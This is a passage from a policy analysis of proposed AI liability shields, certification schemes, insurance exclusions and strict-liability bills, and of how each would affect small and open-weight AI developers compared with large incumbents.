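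In the meantime, a developer below both thresholds would have faced full liability for a disaster that a larger rival could cause without liability. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a startup could spend $50 million to match a model that had cost $500 million a year earlier. The startup's model might be just as dangerous, but only the older model would be covered by the liability shield. A developer planning a $95 million training run could spend a little more to cross the threshold, but one with $50 million could not.

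The bill also left out companies that build products on other firms' models, because it protected only developers that had trained a frontier model themselves. Victims who could not sue the developer would have had a strong reason to sue the startup whose product used the model.

OpenAI testified for SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses, "small and big," use the technology (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI also argued for a federal framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. The bill fit that aim because it accepted compliance with outside frameworks and would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had similarly asked California's governor to let such frameworks count toward state requirements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks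 for State Law Compliance*).

Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would have qualified for the same immunity. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill that required safety plans and incident reports. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that also backed the rival bill, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a Wired report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026).

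By May, OpenAI had changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," it told the Illinois Senate, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. It said it had backed the bill to promote common national standards and had been silent about the safe harbor. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, because the bill offered developers the safe harbor in return for what they published, and its sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI." The bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

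### Private certification

Under other proposals, developers would have earned protection by paying for an outside examination. The original version of California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could have defeated the lawsuit by showing that the certificate was valid at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this protection as near-total immunity.

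Unlike SB 3444, the original SB 813 had no size threshold, and it protected both the developer of a certified model and the companies that used it. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems with a certified driving system but still puts it on the road. If one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

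This design could have helped small businesses that build on other firms' models, but certification might have been costly for a small developer. Certifiers had to decide which updates required a new certificate, so a developer that changed its model often could have paid repeatedly. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies had the necessary expertise. With so few competitors, certifiers could have charged high prices.

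The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed the bill even though it offered immunity. They complained that certifiers would exclude industry's perspective, and the Chamber added that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because they thought courts could already take good safety standards into account. The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which covered only developers.

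The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 does not shield developers from liability. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognizing expert AI auditors, but developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action," according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers could already offer their good practices as evidence, as Weil and Arnold noted, but an audit under the new law may be more convincing.

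Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, suggests a similar system with more government supervision. A public commission would license several competing private bodies. A developer that chose to join one would undergo an annual audit, and in return nobody could sue it in tort over harm from other people's misuse of its models. It would remain liable for its own use of them, for instance if a model escaped during internal testing. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

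He compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also points out that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a small company built an AI agent on Anthropic's model and the agent caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it were barely at fault. If he is right, the largest developers would gain the most from his safe harbor, even apart from their ability to pay for the audits.

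Ball gives no price for certification. He expects competition to hold costs down and suggests that some certifiers could specialize in startups or open-weight developers. But the Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Ball would address this by letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license. That would end the protection of every developer the certifier had certified, so an entrant could lose its protection because the certifier had been too lenient with another developer.

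One of Ball's variations would probably suit entrants better. The full safe harbor would apply only to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage, and protection would weaken or end above that. SB 3444, by contrast, protected developers only from liability for the largest disasters. Ball's variation would protect a small developer from many lawsuits that could ruin it, while a rich one could still be held liable for catastrophes.

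The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, has no certifier. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would make a developer immune when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used its product for a client and the product made an error, unless the developer had been reckless. The professional would still owe the client a duty of care. The bill was not written for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic.

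A developer of any size could qualify by publishing three things:

- a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests and limitations;
- its model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters;
- a guide for professionals to the product's known failures.

It would have to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault.

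To qualify under the bill, a developer's model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," so the requirement may be more expensive than it looks. If the largest developers publish hundreds of pages of test results, a court could expect something similar from a startup. Those developers could then make qualifying more expensive for others by doing more themselves. But the bill does not define a peer, so a court might instead compare the startup with other startups.

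| Proposal | Who checks the developer | What it shields | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Nobody | Very large harms from certain weapons or autonomous crimes | Two published documents |
| SB 813, original | Private certifier | Nearly all injury and property claims | Certification, with renewals |
| SB 813, as signed | Auditor, if the developer hires one | Nothing | Nothing |
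| RISE Act | Nobody | Errors in licensed professionals' work | Published documents, with updates |
| Ball's proposal | Private certifier | Tort claims over misuse by others | Yearly audits |

Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, companies that sell anti-terrorism products can already apply to the US Department of Homeland Security for a safe harbor. If the department approves a product, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry. The department may not require so much insurance that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. Because the department sets the cap for each seller within that limit, the cap is more useful to a small company than a single figure in the billions would be.

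The burden lies mainly in the application. A seller has to show that its product is safe and effective, and provide details of its finances and insurance. That is reasonable for a baggage scanner that will stay on the market for ten years. But frontier AI models lose much of their market share within months, so if a department took four months to review each one, much of the model's commercial life would be over before the protection began. A large developer could pay permanent staff to handle applications, but a startup could not easily do so.

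### Evidence from European privacy rules

The best evidence on whether compliance costs favor large technology firms comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR is mandatory and enforced with fines, whereas firms can avoid the costs of qualifying for a safe harbor by forgoing its protection.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 the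 overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

Small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them. AI developers without a certificate could lose business in a similar way if customers decided they were too risky to buy from. But most of the increase in concentration disappeared within a year, so the study only weakly supports a prediction of lasting entrenchment.

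Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on entry. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the regulation caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a modest legal cost can make them not worth keeping. A frontier developer has usually raised a great deal of money before its first release and would not give up over a similar cost.

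### Exemptions for small developers

Defenders of frontier AI rules can reply that recent state laws spare small developers. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a later version of the bill Anthropic had preferred to SB 3444. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed the legislature.

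The main duties in the Illinois law apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 2028, these companies will need an outside audit every year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law does not give victims a new right to sue, and it does not create a safe harbor for developers.

For a developer with revenue far below $500 million, the exemption removes the fixed-cost objection to these laws. A firm near the threshold is in a harder position. If the audit and related work cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for the incumbent with $40 billion, but almost 4% for a developer with $510 million. If the smaller developer kept 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it would need $100 million in sales above the threshold to cover the cost. It might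 do better to stay just under $500 million unless it expected to pass $600 million. If the audit cost $2 million, crossing the threshold would reduce its profit only if revenue stayed below $510 million.

A successful AI company would not stay in that range for long. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. At that rate, a developer's annualized revenue would rise from $500 million to $600 million in about four weeks. Because the law counts the previous calendar year's revenue, the developer would have some time to prepare before the duties began. The threshold matters more to a developer that is growing slowly and has thin margins.

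Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's resources. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence, a startup founded by former researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had raised $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation. A company like that could train a $150 million model before it had many customers. Illinois would exempt it from audits, and SB 3444 would have given it immunity.

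An exemption from duties doesn't fully protect a small developer in court. If every large developer has an annual audit, audits may become common industry practice, and a victim's lawyer can ask why the exempt developer had none. The developer can answer that the legislature thought audits unnecessary for a firm of its size, but a jury would decide how much weight to give that answer.

A size threshold saves small developers money in a law that imposes duties, but in SB 3444's safe harbor it denied them protection that their larger rivals could get almost for free. The exemptions in the state laws therefore do not rebut the charge that a safe harbor favors incumbents, unless the safe harbor also lets exempt developers opt in at a price they can afford.

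## How unlimited exposure weighs on smaller entrants

A startup without a liability cap or safe harbor can lose no more than it owns, however much a jury awards. But much of the burden of liability comes before trial, and the startup bears that in full. It has to pay legal bills every month, and investors, customers and insurers may refuse to deal with it.

### The cost of winning

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution still has to pay to prove it. Suppose a defense costs $5 million a year for four years. Each year's cost would be about 0.01% of revenue for an incumbent that takes in $40 billion a year and 5% for an entrant that takes in $100 million.

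AI cases may cost more than most because courts have settled few of the legal questions they raise. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define who pays when an AI agent does damage, or how careful a developer must be. The first companies to be sued pay the legal costs of resolving these questions for everyone else. Most of them are not yet profitable, so they pay out of insurance and venture funding, according to the economics site EconoFact.

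Lawyers who work for a share of the damages have little reason to sue a company that cannot pay. This protects some startups, but not those with rich partners. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after forming an intense bond with a chatbot from the startup Character.AI, and she sued the startup and Google. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, recounts that a judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025. Google can easily afford years of litigation, unlike many startups.

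A liability cap doesn't help with legal fees, but immunity does, as does a safe harbor if the developer can prove compliance early enough for a judge to end the case before trial.

Fear of a trial can also force a company to settle. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that the company had told the court it felt "inordinate pressure" to avoid a trial that could have cost it as much as $1 trillion. The settlement equaled about 30% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time and 12% of the $13 billion it had just raised. Experts told Fortune (2025) that other large AI companies would probably have to pay similar amounts to settle such cases.

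A small startup could not have paid what Anthropic paid to settle the authors' copyright suit, although the authors might have accepted much less from a company with nothing more to give. The case is also imperfect evidence for a liability cap, because Illinois SB 3444 and similar proposals address catastrophic harm and would not have covered copyright claims. And Anthropic had used a library of pirated books, a risk that a careful entrant could avoid.

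### Investors and founders

Investors in a company can normally lose only the money they put in. Venture funds expect many of their companies to fail and spread their money accordingly, so a small chance of ruin should not deter them much. The entrant in the earlier example had a 1.1% chance each year of a disaster that would bankrupt it, or about 5% over five years. Most startups face much larger risks.

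Spreading money across several AI developers doesn't protect an investor if one event damages them all, such as a ruling that makes every developer strictly liable. Founders are more exposed than funds because most of their wealth is in one company. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of ruin is 1% or 10%. At 10%, a company has a 59% chance of surviving five years. An investor who can't tell which figure is right may demand a larger share of the company or put the money elsewhere.

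A lawsuit already under way is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a startup with $100 million in assets has an even chance of losing a $200 million case. If an investor adds $100 million and the startup loses, the victims take all $200 million, including the investor's money. A $50 million cap would leave the company with $150 million even if it lost, so the investment might still make sense. A $10 billion cap wouldn't help, because it is far larger than the claim.

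Larger developers can pay claims out of new investment and still have plenty left. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering doing so in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Insurance Journal (2025). There are no good public figures on how often investors turn down smaller developers because of liability, so this is the least documented way that liability could deter entry.

### Promises to customers and suppliers

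Business customers often want an indemnity, a promise that the developer will cover their losses if someone sues them over its product. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that it had given some indemnities with no upper limit. Its standard business terms cover copyright claims over its training data and its models' output, with some exceptions, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. After the settlement with authors, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) predicted that customers might ask for stronger promises about where training data came from.

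An entrant can sign the same promise but has less money to back it. If a bank might lose $500 million in a lawsuit, a developer with $131 billion in cash can cover the full loss. An entrant with $100 million can cover at most a fifth of it, and less if other customers claim at the same time. The bank might reasonably choose the incumbent even if the entrant's model were slightly better.

Startups that build products on a large developer's model also take on contractual obligations to that developer. ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic* records a clause in Anthropic's terms that requires business customers to indemnify Anthropic. A startup could therefore owe money to both Anthropic and its own customers after the same accident. A statute that capped only what victims could recover would leave these contractual debts in place.

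### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurance could solve several of these problems, but many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI liability. With coverage, a startup would pay a known premium instead of risking ruin, the insurer would usually pay the startup's lawyers, and customers would have more reason to trust the startup's promises.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for American insurers. It now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which many businesses buy to cover injuries and damage to other people. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

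- The broadest one excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes libel.
- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The exclusions began taking effect in January 2026.

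Insurers have not yet withdrawn completely from covering AI. Most of their policies do not mention it, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). That may help a startup, but the startup could also have to fight its insurer in court while defending itself against the victim. New firms are entering the market too. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026). But its product is for companies that use agents, and $10 million would cover little of a developer's liability for a disaster.

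Where insurers do offer cover, they struggle to price it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to face many of the same problems with AI that they had with cyberattacks. Insurers had few records of past attacks, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them so badly that they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They still cannot measure a company's security well, so they mostly base premiums on its revenue or industry.

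If insurers priced AI risk by revenue, an entrant would pay a small premium even if its model was as dangerous as an incumbent's. But it would get no discount for being unusually careful, and an insurer might want to examine its model before covering it at all. A $200,000 examination would add 20% to a $1 million premium but only 0.4% to a $50 million one. If insurers can't examine models, they may charge everyone extra for the uncertainty, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned (*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Insurance Business).

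The leading laboratories have trouble buying enough insurance too. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, according to people familiar with the policy, though another person put the figure much lower. All agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's broker, said the market lacked "enough capacity" for model providers, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The company added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

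The shortage of multibillion-dollar policies affects incumbents most, because a company with $100 million has no use for one. An entrant needs a policy for perhaps $20 million that does not exclude its main product. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to revive the market, including a federal backstop, under which the government would bear part of the largest losses. A backstop would help entrants only if it led insurers to sell small policies as well as large ones.

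### Developers that can insure themselves

A rich company that cannot buy insurance can set aside its own money. OpenAI has discussed creating a "captive," an insurer owned and funded by the company it covers. A captive does not spread risk among unrelated companies, so it works only for a business that could bear the loss anyway. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), and 0.5% of that would have matched its reported $300 million of cover.

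Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement, according to Sellers. The settlement would now be about 1.1% of Anthropic's cash, but it is more than twice what Recursive Superintelligence, an unusually well-funded startup, had raised.

Self-insurance is probably incumbents' clearest advantage under unlimited liability, because it also makes their indemnities believable. But this advantage comes from having money, which also lets them outspend rivals on research, computing and staff.

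### Frazier and Weil

In June 2025, Frazier and Gabriel Weil, the law professor who later criticized SB 3444, disagreed about whether liability burdens small developers. In his AI Frontiers article, Frazier warned that lawmakers were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states. Companies might have to comply with dozens of laws containing vague terms such as "unreasonable risk," and smaller laboratories may lack the compliance teams that large ones have. Frazier also feared that states with too little expertise would enforce their laws unevenly and harm small companies most. He wanted Congress to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

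Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability scales with risk, because a company pays damages only if it hurts someone, whereas regulation costs money up front whether or not a product is dangerous. He added that strict liability contains no list of duties that could vary from state to state.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill on this principle. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals people's identities. The developer would have to pay if the same conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

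Frazier is right that compliance costs weigh more on small companies. But much of his evidence concerns regulation, which a cap on damages would not remove. One of his examples, New York's RAISE Act, required written safety protocols, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. It applied to models built with vast amounts of computing power or money, so it would not have covered most of the small companies he worried about.

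Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar complaint about state laws to Marketplace (2025) on behalf of the startups his firm invests in. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, adds that large companies can afford the legal teams and insurance that startups cannot. But Lyons wants courts to apply ordinary negligence, fraud and discrimination law to AI, which is an argument against special liability but not for a special shield.

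Weil is right that a developer whose product rarely hurts anyone should expect to pay little in damages, whatever its size. His argument is weaker on legal fees, which depend more on how complicated a case is than on how dangerous the product is. Even under strict liability, a victim has to show that the model caused the harm. Under the Rhode Island bill, the two sides could also spend months arguing over what the user should have foreseen.

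Weil says people exaggerate how much liability would chill innovation, because a technology as valuable as AI would still attract investment. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but small companies might not get that investment.

Frazier and Weil also seem to differ on whether losing an entrant is always bad. When an entrant could cause the same disasters as an incumbent, liability takes a far larger share of its revenue. Frazier could call that an unfair burden on a small competitor. On Weil's reasoning, the entrant pays too little, because bankruptcy leaves most of the harm with its victims. That reasoning also implies that the entrant's product may not be worth the danger if paying the full cost would put the entrant out of business.

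### The offshore drilling cap

American oil companies made a similar argument in 2010. The Oil Pollution Act had exposed tanker owners to very large claims, but it gave offshore drillers more protection. It required drillers to pay for cleanup but capped other damages, such as lost income from fishing and tourism, at $75 million per spill. After BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on April 20, Democratic senators proposed raising the cap to $10 billion.

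For a small driller, a $10 billion liability cap was hardly different from no cap. Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, helped block the bill. According to Democracy Now!, she said that $10 billion of strict liability would make it impossible, or nearly so, for anyone smaller than the largest private and national oil companies to get financing or insurance.

The insurance figures gave her some support. Before the spill, insurers worldwide could provide a little over $1.5 billion of cover for offshore pollution claims, and they were already cutting that by at least 15%, according to Hart Energy. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, quoted a letter from the insurer Lloyd & Partners saying any significant increase would force companies to insure themselves (Insurance Times' *Despite "uninsurable" objections, US moves to scrap limit*). Foley (2010), in *Partner Vincent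 Foley Provides Congressional Testimony on Oil Pollution Liability*, told senators that small and mid-size operators would be unable to buy the necessary insurance.

The best-known figures came from IHS Global Insight's *The Economic Impact of the Gulf of Mexico* (2010), a study of the "independents," the drillers outside the big oil companies. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Study outlines economic impact of independents in gulf*, excluding them from the deepwater Gulf could eliminate 265,000 jobs and $106 billion in tax revenue by 2020. If they left the Gulf entirely, the losses would be 300,000 jobs and $147 billion. Offshore's *Study assesses independents' impact on GoM economy* (2010) reported that Cobalt International Energy, an independent with deepwater projects in the Gulf, commissioned the study.

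These figures estimate what would happen if the independents left, without showing that lifting the cap would make them leave. A week later, the House Natural Resources Committee's *Eliminating Liability Limits Kills Independent Producers* (2010) put the larger figures in its headline as a possible consequence of ending the cap, which treats every independent's departure as likely.

Supporters of a higher cap pointed out that BP earned more than $75 million in a day. One senator asked why an oil company should have a low cap when ordinary drivers and people who install solar panels have none (Congressional Record, 2010). That is a good argument about fairness, but someone who installs solar panels is not going to cause billions of dollars of damage. Other critics of the cap thought deepwater oil was profitable enough for drilling to continue without it, and that the cap left victims or taxpayers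 to bear the losses above it.

There was also room for compromise on the oil spill liability cap. In May 2010, members of the Senate energy committee agreed that the cap had to rise but not by how much (Snow, *Senate panel raises questions in call for higher liability cap*, 2010). On June 30, another Senate committee voted to abolish it retroactively (Claims Journal, *Senate Committee Votes to End Oil Spill Liability Cap Retroactively*, 2010). BP had already agreed to set up a $20 billion fund for claims.

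The full Senate never passed the bill, so the cap stayed in place and the independents' prediction was never tested. In late 2014 the Interior Department raised the cap to about $134 million, roughly in line with inflation. Earlier that year, Hackedorn (2014) told a House committee that Cobalt was developing one deepwater field and appraising two others.

Experience with tankers gives some reason to doubt that unlimited liability discourages smaller companies more than large ones, because it was large companies that planned to pull back after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But training a frontier model is more like drilling a deepwater well, which takes far more money than running one old tanker.

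### Telling liability apart from the cost of computing

The price of computing alone could explain why few companies compete at the frontier. In the earlier examples, liability cost the entrant at most $55 million a year, while a single training run at SB 3444's threshold cost about $139 million. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has already committed to buy. Removing all liability would still leave most of an entrant's financial problem unsolved. Investors also gave Recursive Superintelligence its $650 million when there was no general cap on damages, although funding figures leave out founders who never tried to raise money.

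To separate the effect of liability from that of computing costs, researchers would need cases where liability changed but the price of computing did not. State laws could provide some. If Rhode Island adopted strict liability and small developers stopped serving customers there but stayed in neighboring states, computing costs could not be the reason. If large developers left as well, the law would be discouraging AI business in general, not favoring incumbents.

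State regulators approved the insurance exclusions at different rates, which allows another comparison. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS. Researchers could check whether fewer AI companies started there afterward than in similar states. The best companies to study would be those that adapt existing models for risky uses such as medical advice, since they need relatively little computing power but could face large claims. Insurers' records would also help if they showed how often small developers asked for cover, what price they were quoted, and whether those refused went ahead anyway.

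## Why open-weight developers are exposed differently

A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can switch the model off if it turns out to be dangerous, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. Small open-weight developers face the same legal bills and insurance problems as other small firms. They also lose most ways to limit a disaster after release, and they may earn very little from the model that causes it.

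### What a developer gives up by publishing

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for suspicious use and close a criminal's account. If the model proves hazardous, the developer can patch or withdraw it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

People who download a model run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask it to do. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, which can remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can bring out harmful behavior. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

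An open-weight developer can publish a safer version of its model, but it cannot make anyone switch, and old copies last as long as somebody keeps them. According to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), everyone who has downloaded widely used open-source software also keeps the permission to use it.

Companies other than the developer may collect most of the revenue from an open-weight model. Anyone with servers can sell access to it, and competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. The developer can therefore be sued over a use that earned it nothing.

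An open-weight developer also earns its income from a model early, while the risk continues. In the three-firm example, a model's two possible disasters accounted for $70 million of expected harm a year. A closed developer could limit the total to that amount by retiring the model after one year. If a published model stayed equally dangerous for five years, the total would be $350 million, although its share of revenue would probably have faded within months. The yearly risk might fall as defenses improved, or rise as people found new ways to alter the model.

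### A claim along the chain

Suppose a developer publishes a coding model with working safeguards. A hobbyist removes them and posts the modified model under a new name, a hosting company sells access to it, and a criminal uses it to write a worm that does $30 billion of damage.

The victims first have to find out which model wrote the worm and which model that one came from, and labels are a poor guide. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications, and found that people strip or replace license terms as they pass material along. No existing tool can check a whole chain automatically. The study measured licenses rather than model ancestry, but a victim's lawyer would depend on much of the same documentation.

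According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know how they will use a model but not where it is weak. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research on the "accountability horizon," a firm's inability to see much beyond the parties it contracts with. An open-weight developer may have no direct dealings with the people who use its model.

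Even if the victims trace the worm to the developer, they may still fail to prove causation. They have to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, which is difficult if the criminal could have used another open model just as well. The developer can also argue that the hobbyist's and the criminal's deliberate acts were intervening causes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) supports shifting liability to deployers and users when someone downstream removes safeguards, although its example is a model accessed through an API.

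But after thousands of such alterations, a developer would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen this one.

Suppose the court holds all four parties responsible and assigns 60% of the harm to the criminal, 25% to the hobbyist, 5% to the host and 10% to the developer. The host has $1 billion in assets, the developer has $100 billion, and the criminal and the hobbyist have almost nothing. The amount the developer pays depends on the state's rule for dividing damages.

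| Rule | Developer pays, no cap | Developer pays, $10bn cap |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $3bn | $3bn |
| Joint and several liability | $29bn to $30bn | $9bn to $10bn |

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full damages from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. Here the developer could recover at most $1 billion, from the host. The cap saves the developer about $20 billion under this rule and nothing under the other rule. A nonprofit with $2 million would lose all of it in every case.

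*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from Superfund, the law on contaminated sites, and making each party liable for its own share unless it can show otherwise. That would greatly help a rich open-weight developer, but a developer that never saw how anyone used its model would find it hard to show otherwise.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California lawmakers debated SB 1047, a bill that required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. It let the state attorney general sue developers, and it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Critics, including open-source developers, objected that nobody can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer and that developers would have to answer for other people's changes to their models.

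The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted part of the objection. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and treated anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model as the developer of the new version. Even with the second change, the original developer would have remained the only one with duties for most altered copies, because removing safeguards costs far less than $10 million.

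Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the veto did not settle the open-source dispute.

SB 53, which California passed a year later, dropped safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The state frontier laws cap total liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy association IAPP. These caps apply to the penalties a state can collect when a developer breaks its rules, so they do not protect the developer from victims' lawsuits.

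A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Open-weight developers' liability would depend largely on whether a copy altered by someone else still counts as their model.

### The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable, without a cap, for a catastrophe that does any of the following:

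- kills at least 100 people;
- seriously injures or sickens at least 500;
- significantly disrupts critical infrastructure;
- causes more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

Illinois SB 3444 would have given developers immunity for some of the same disasters.

A hundred deaths from separate events within twelve months would count, even if they involved several of the same developer's models. For an open-weight developer, every altered copy could add to the total.

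The draft covers a developer only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a model capable of causing such a catastrophe. The number is in brackets, and legislators can change it. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about $139 million.

The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill itself applies that threshold to developers. A developer that had completed one training run of that size would also be strictly liable for a smaller model it published, if that model was dangerous enough. A developer that had never completed one would be exempt, however dangerous its model.

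The summary also says that startups are not covered, but the bill's list of exemptions names only universities, deployers, hosts, cloud companies, users and firms that build products on a model. Most startups would not be covered because their training runs are below the threshold, but the well-funded Recursive Superintelligence could afford a run above it. Nonprofits and volunteers have no exemption of their own either, though few could spend $139 million on one model.

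In the worm case, the hobbyist, the host and the criminal would owe nothing under this bill, although victims could still sue them under other laws. The developer would bear all the strict liability, without the cap that often accompanies this kind of channeling. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. The developer could not pass the cost to its customers or hosts by contract, because the bill voids any promise by a company other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's losses.

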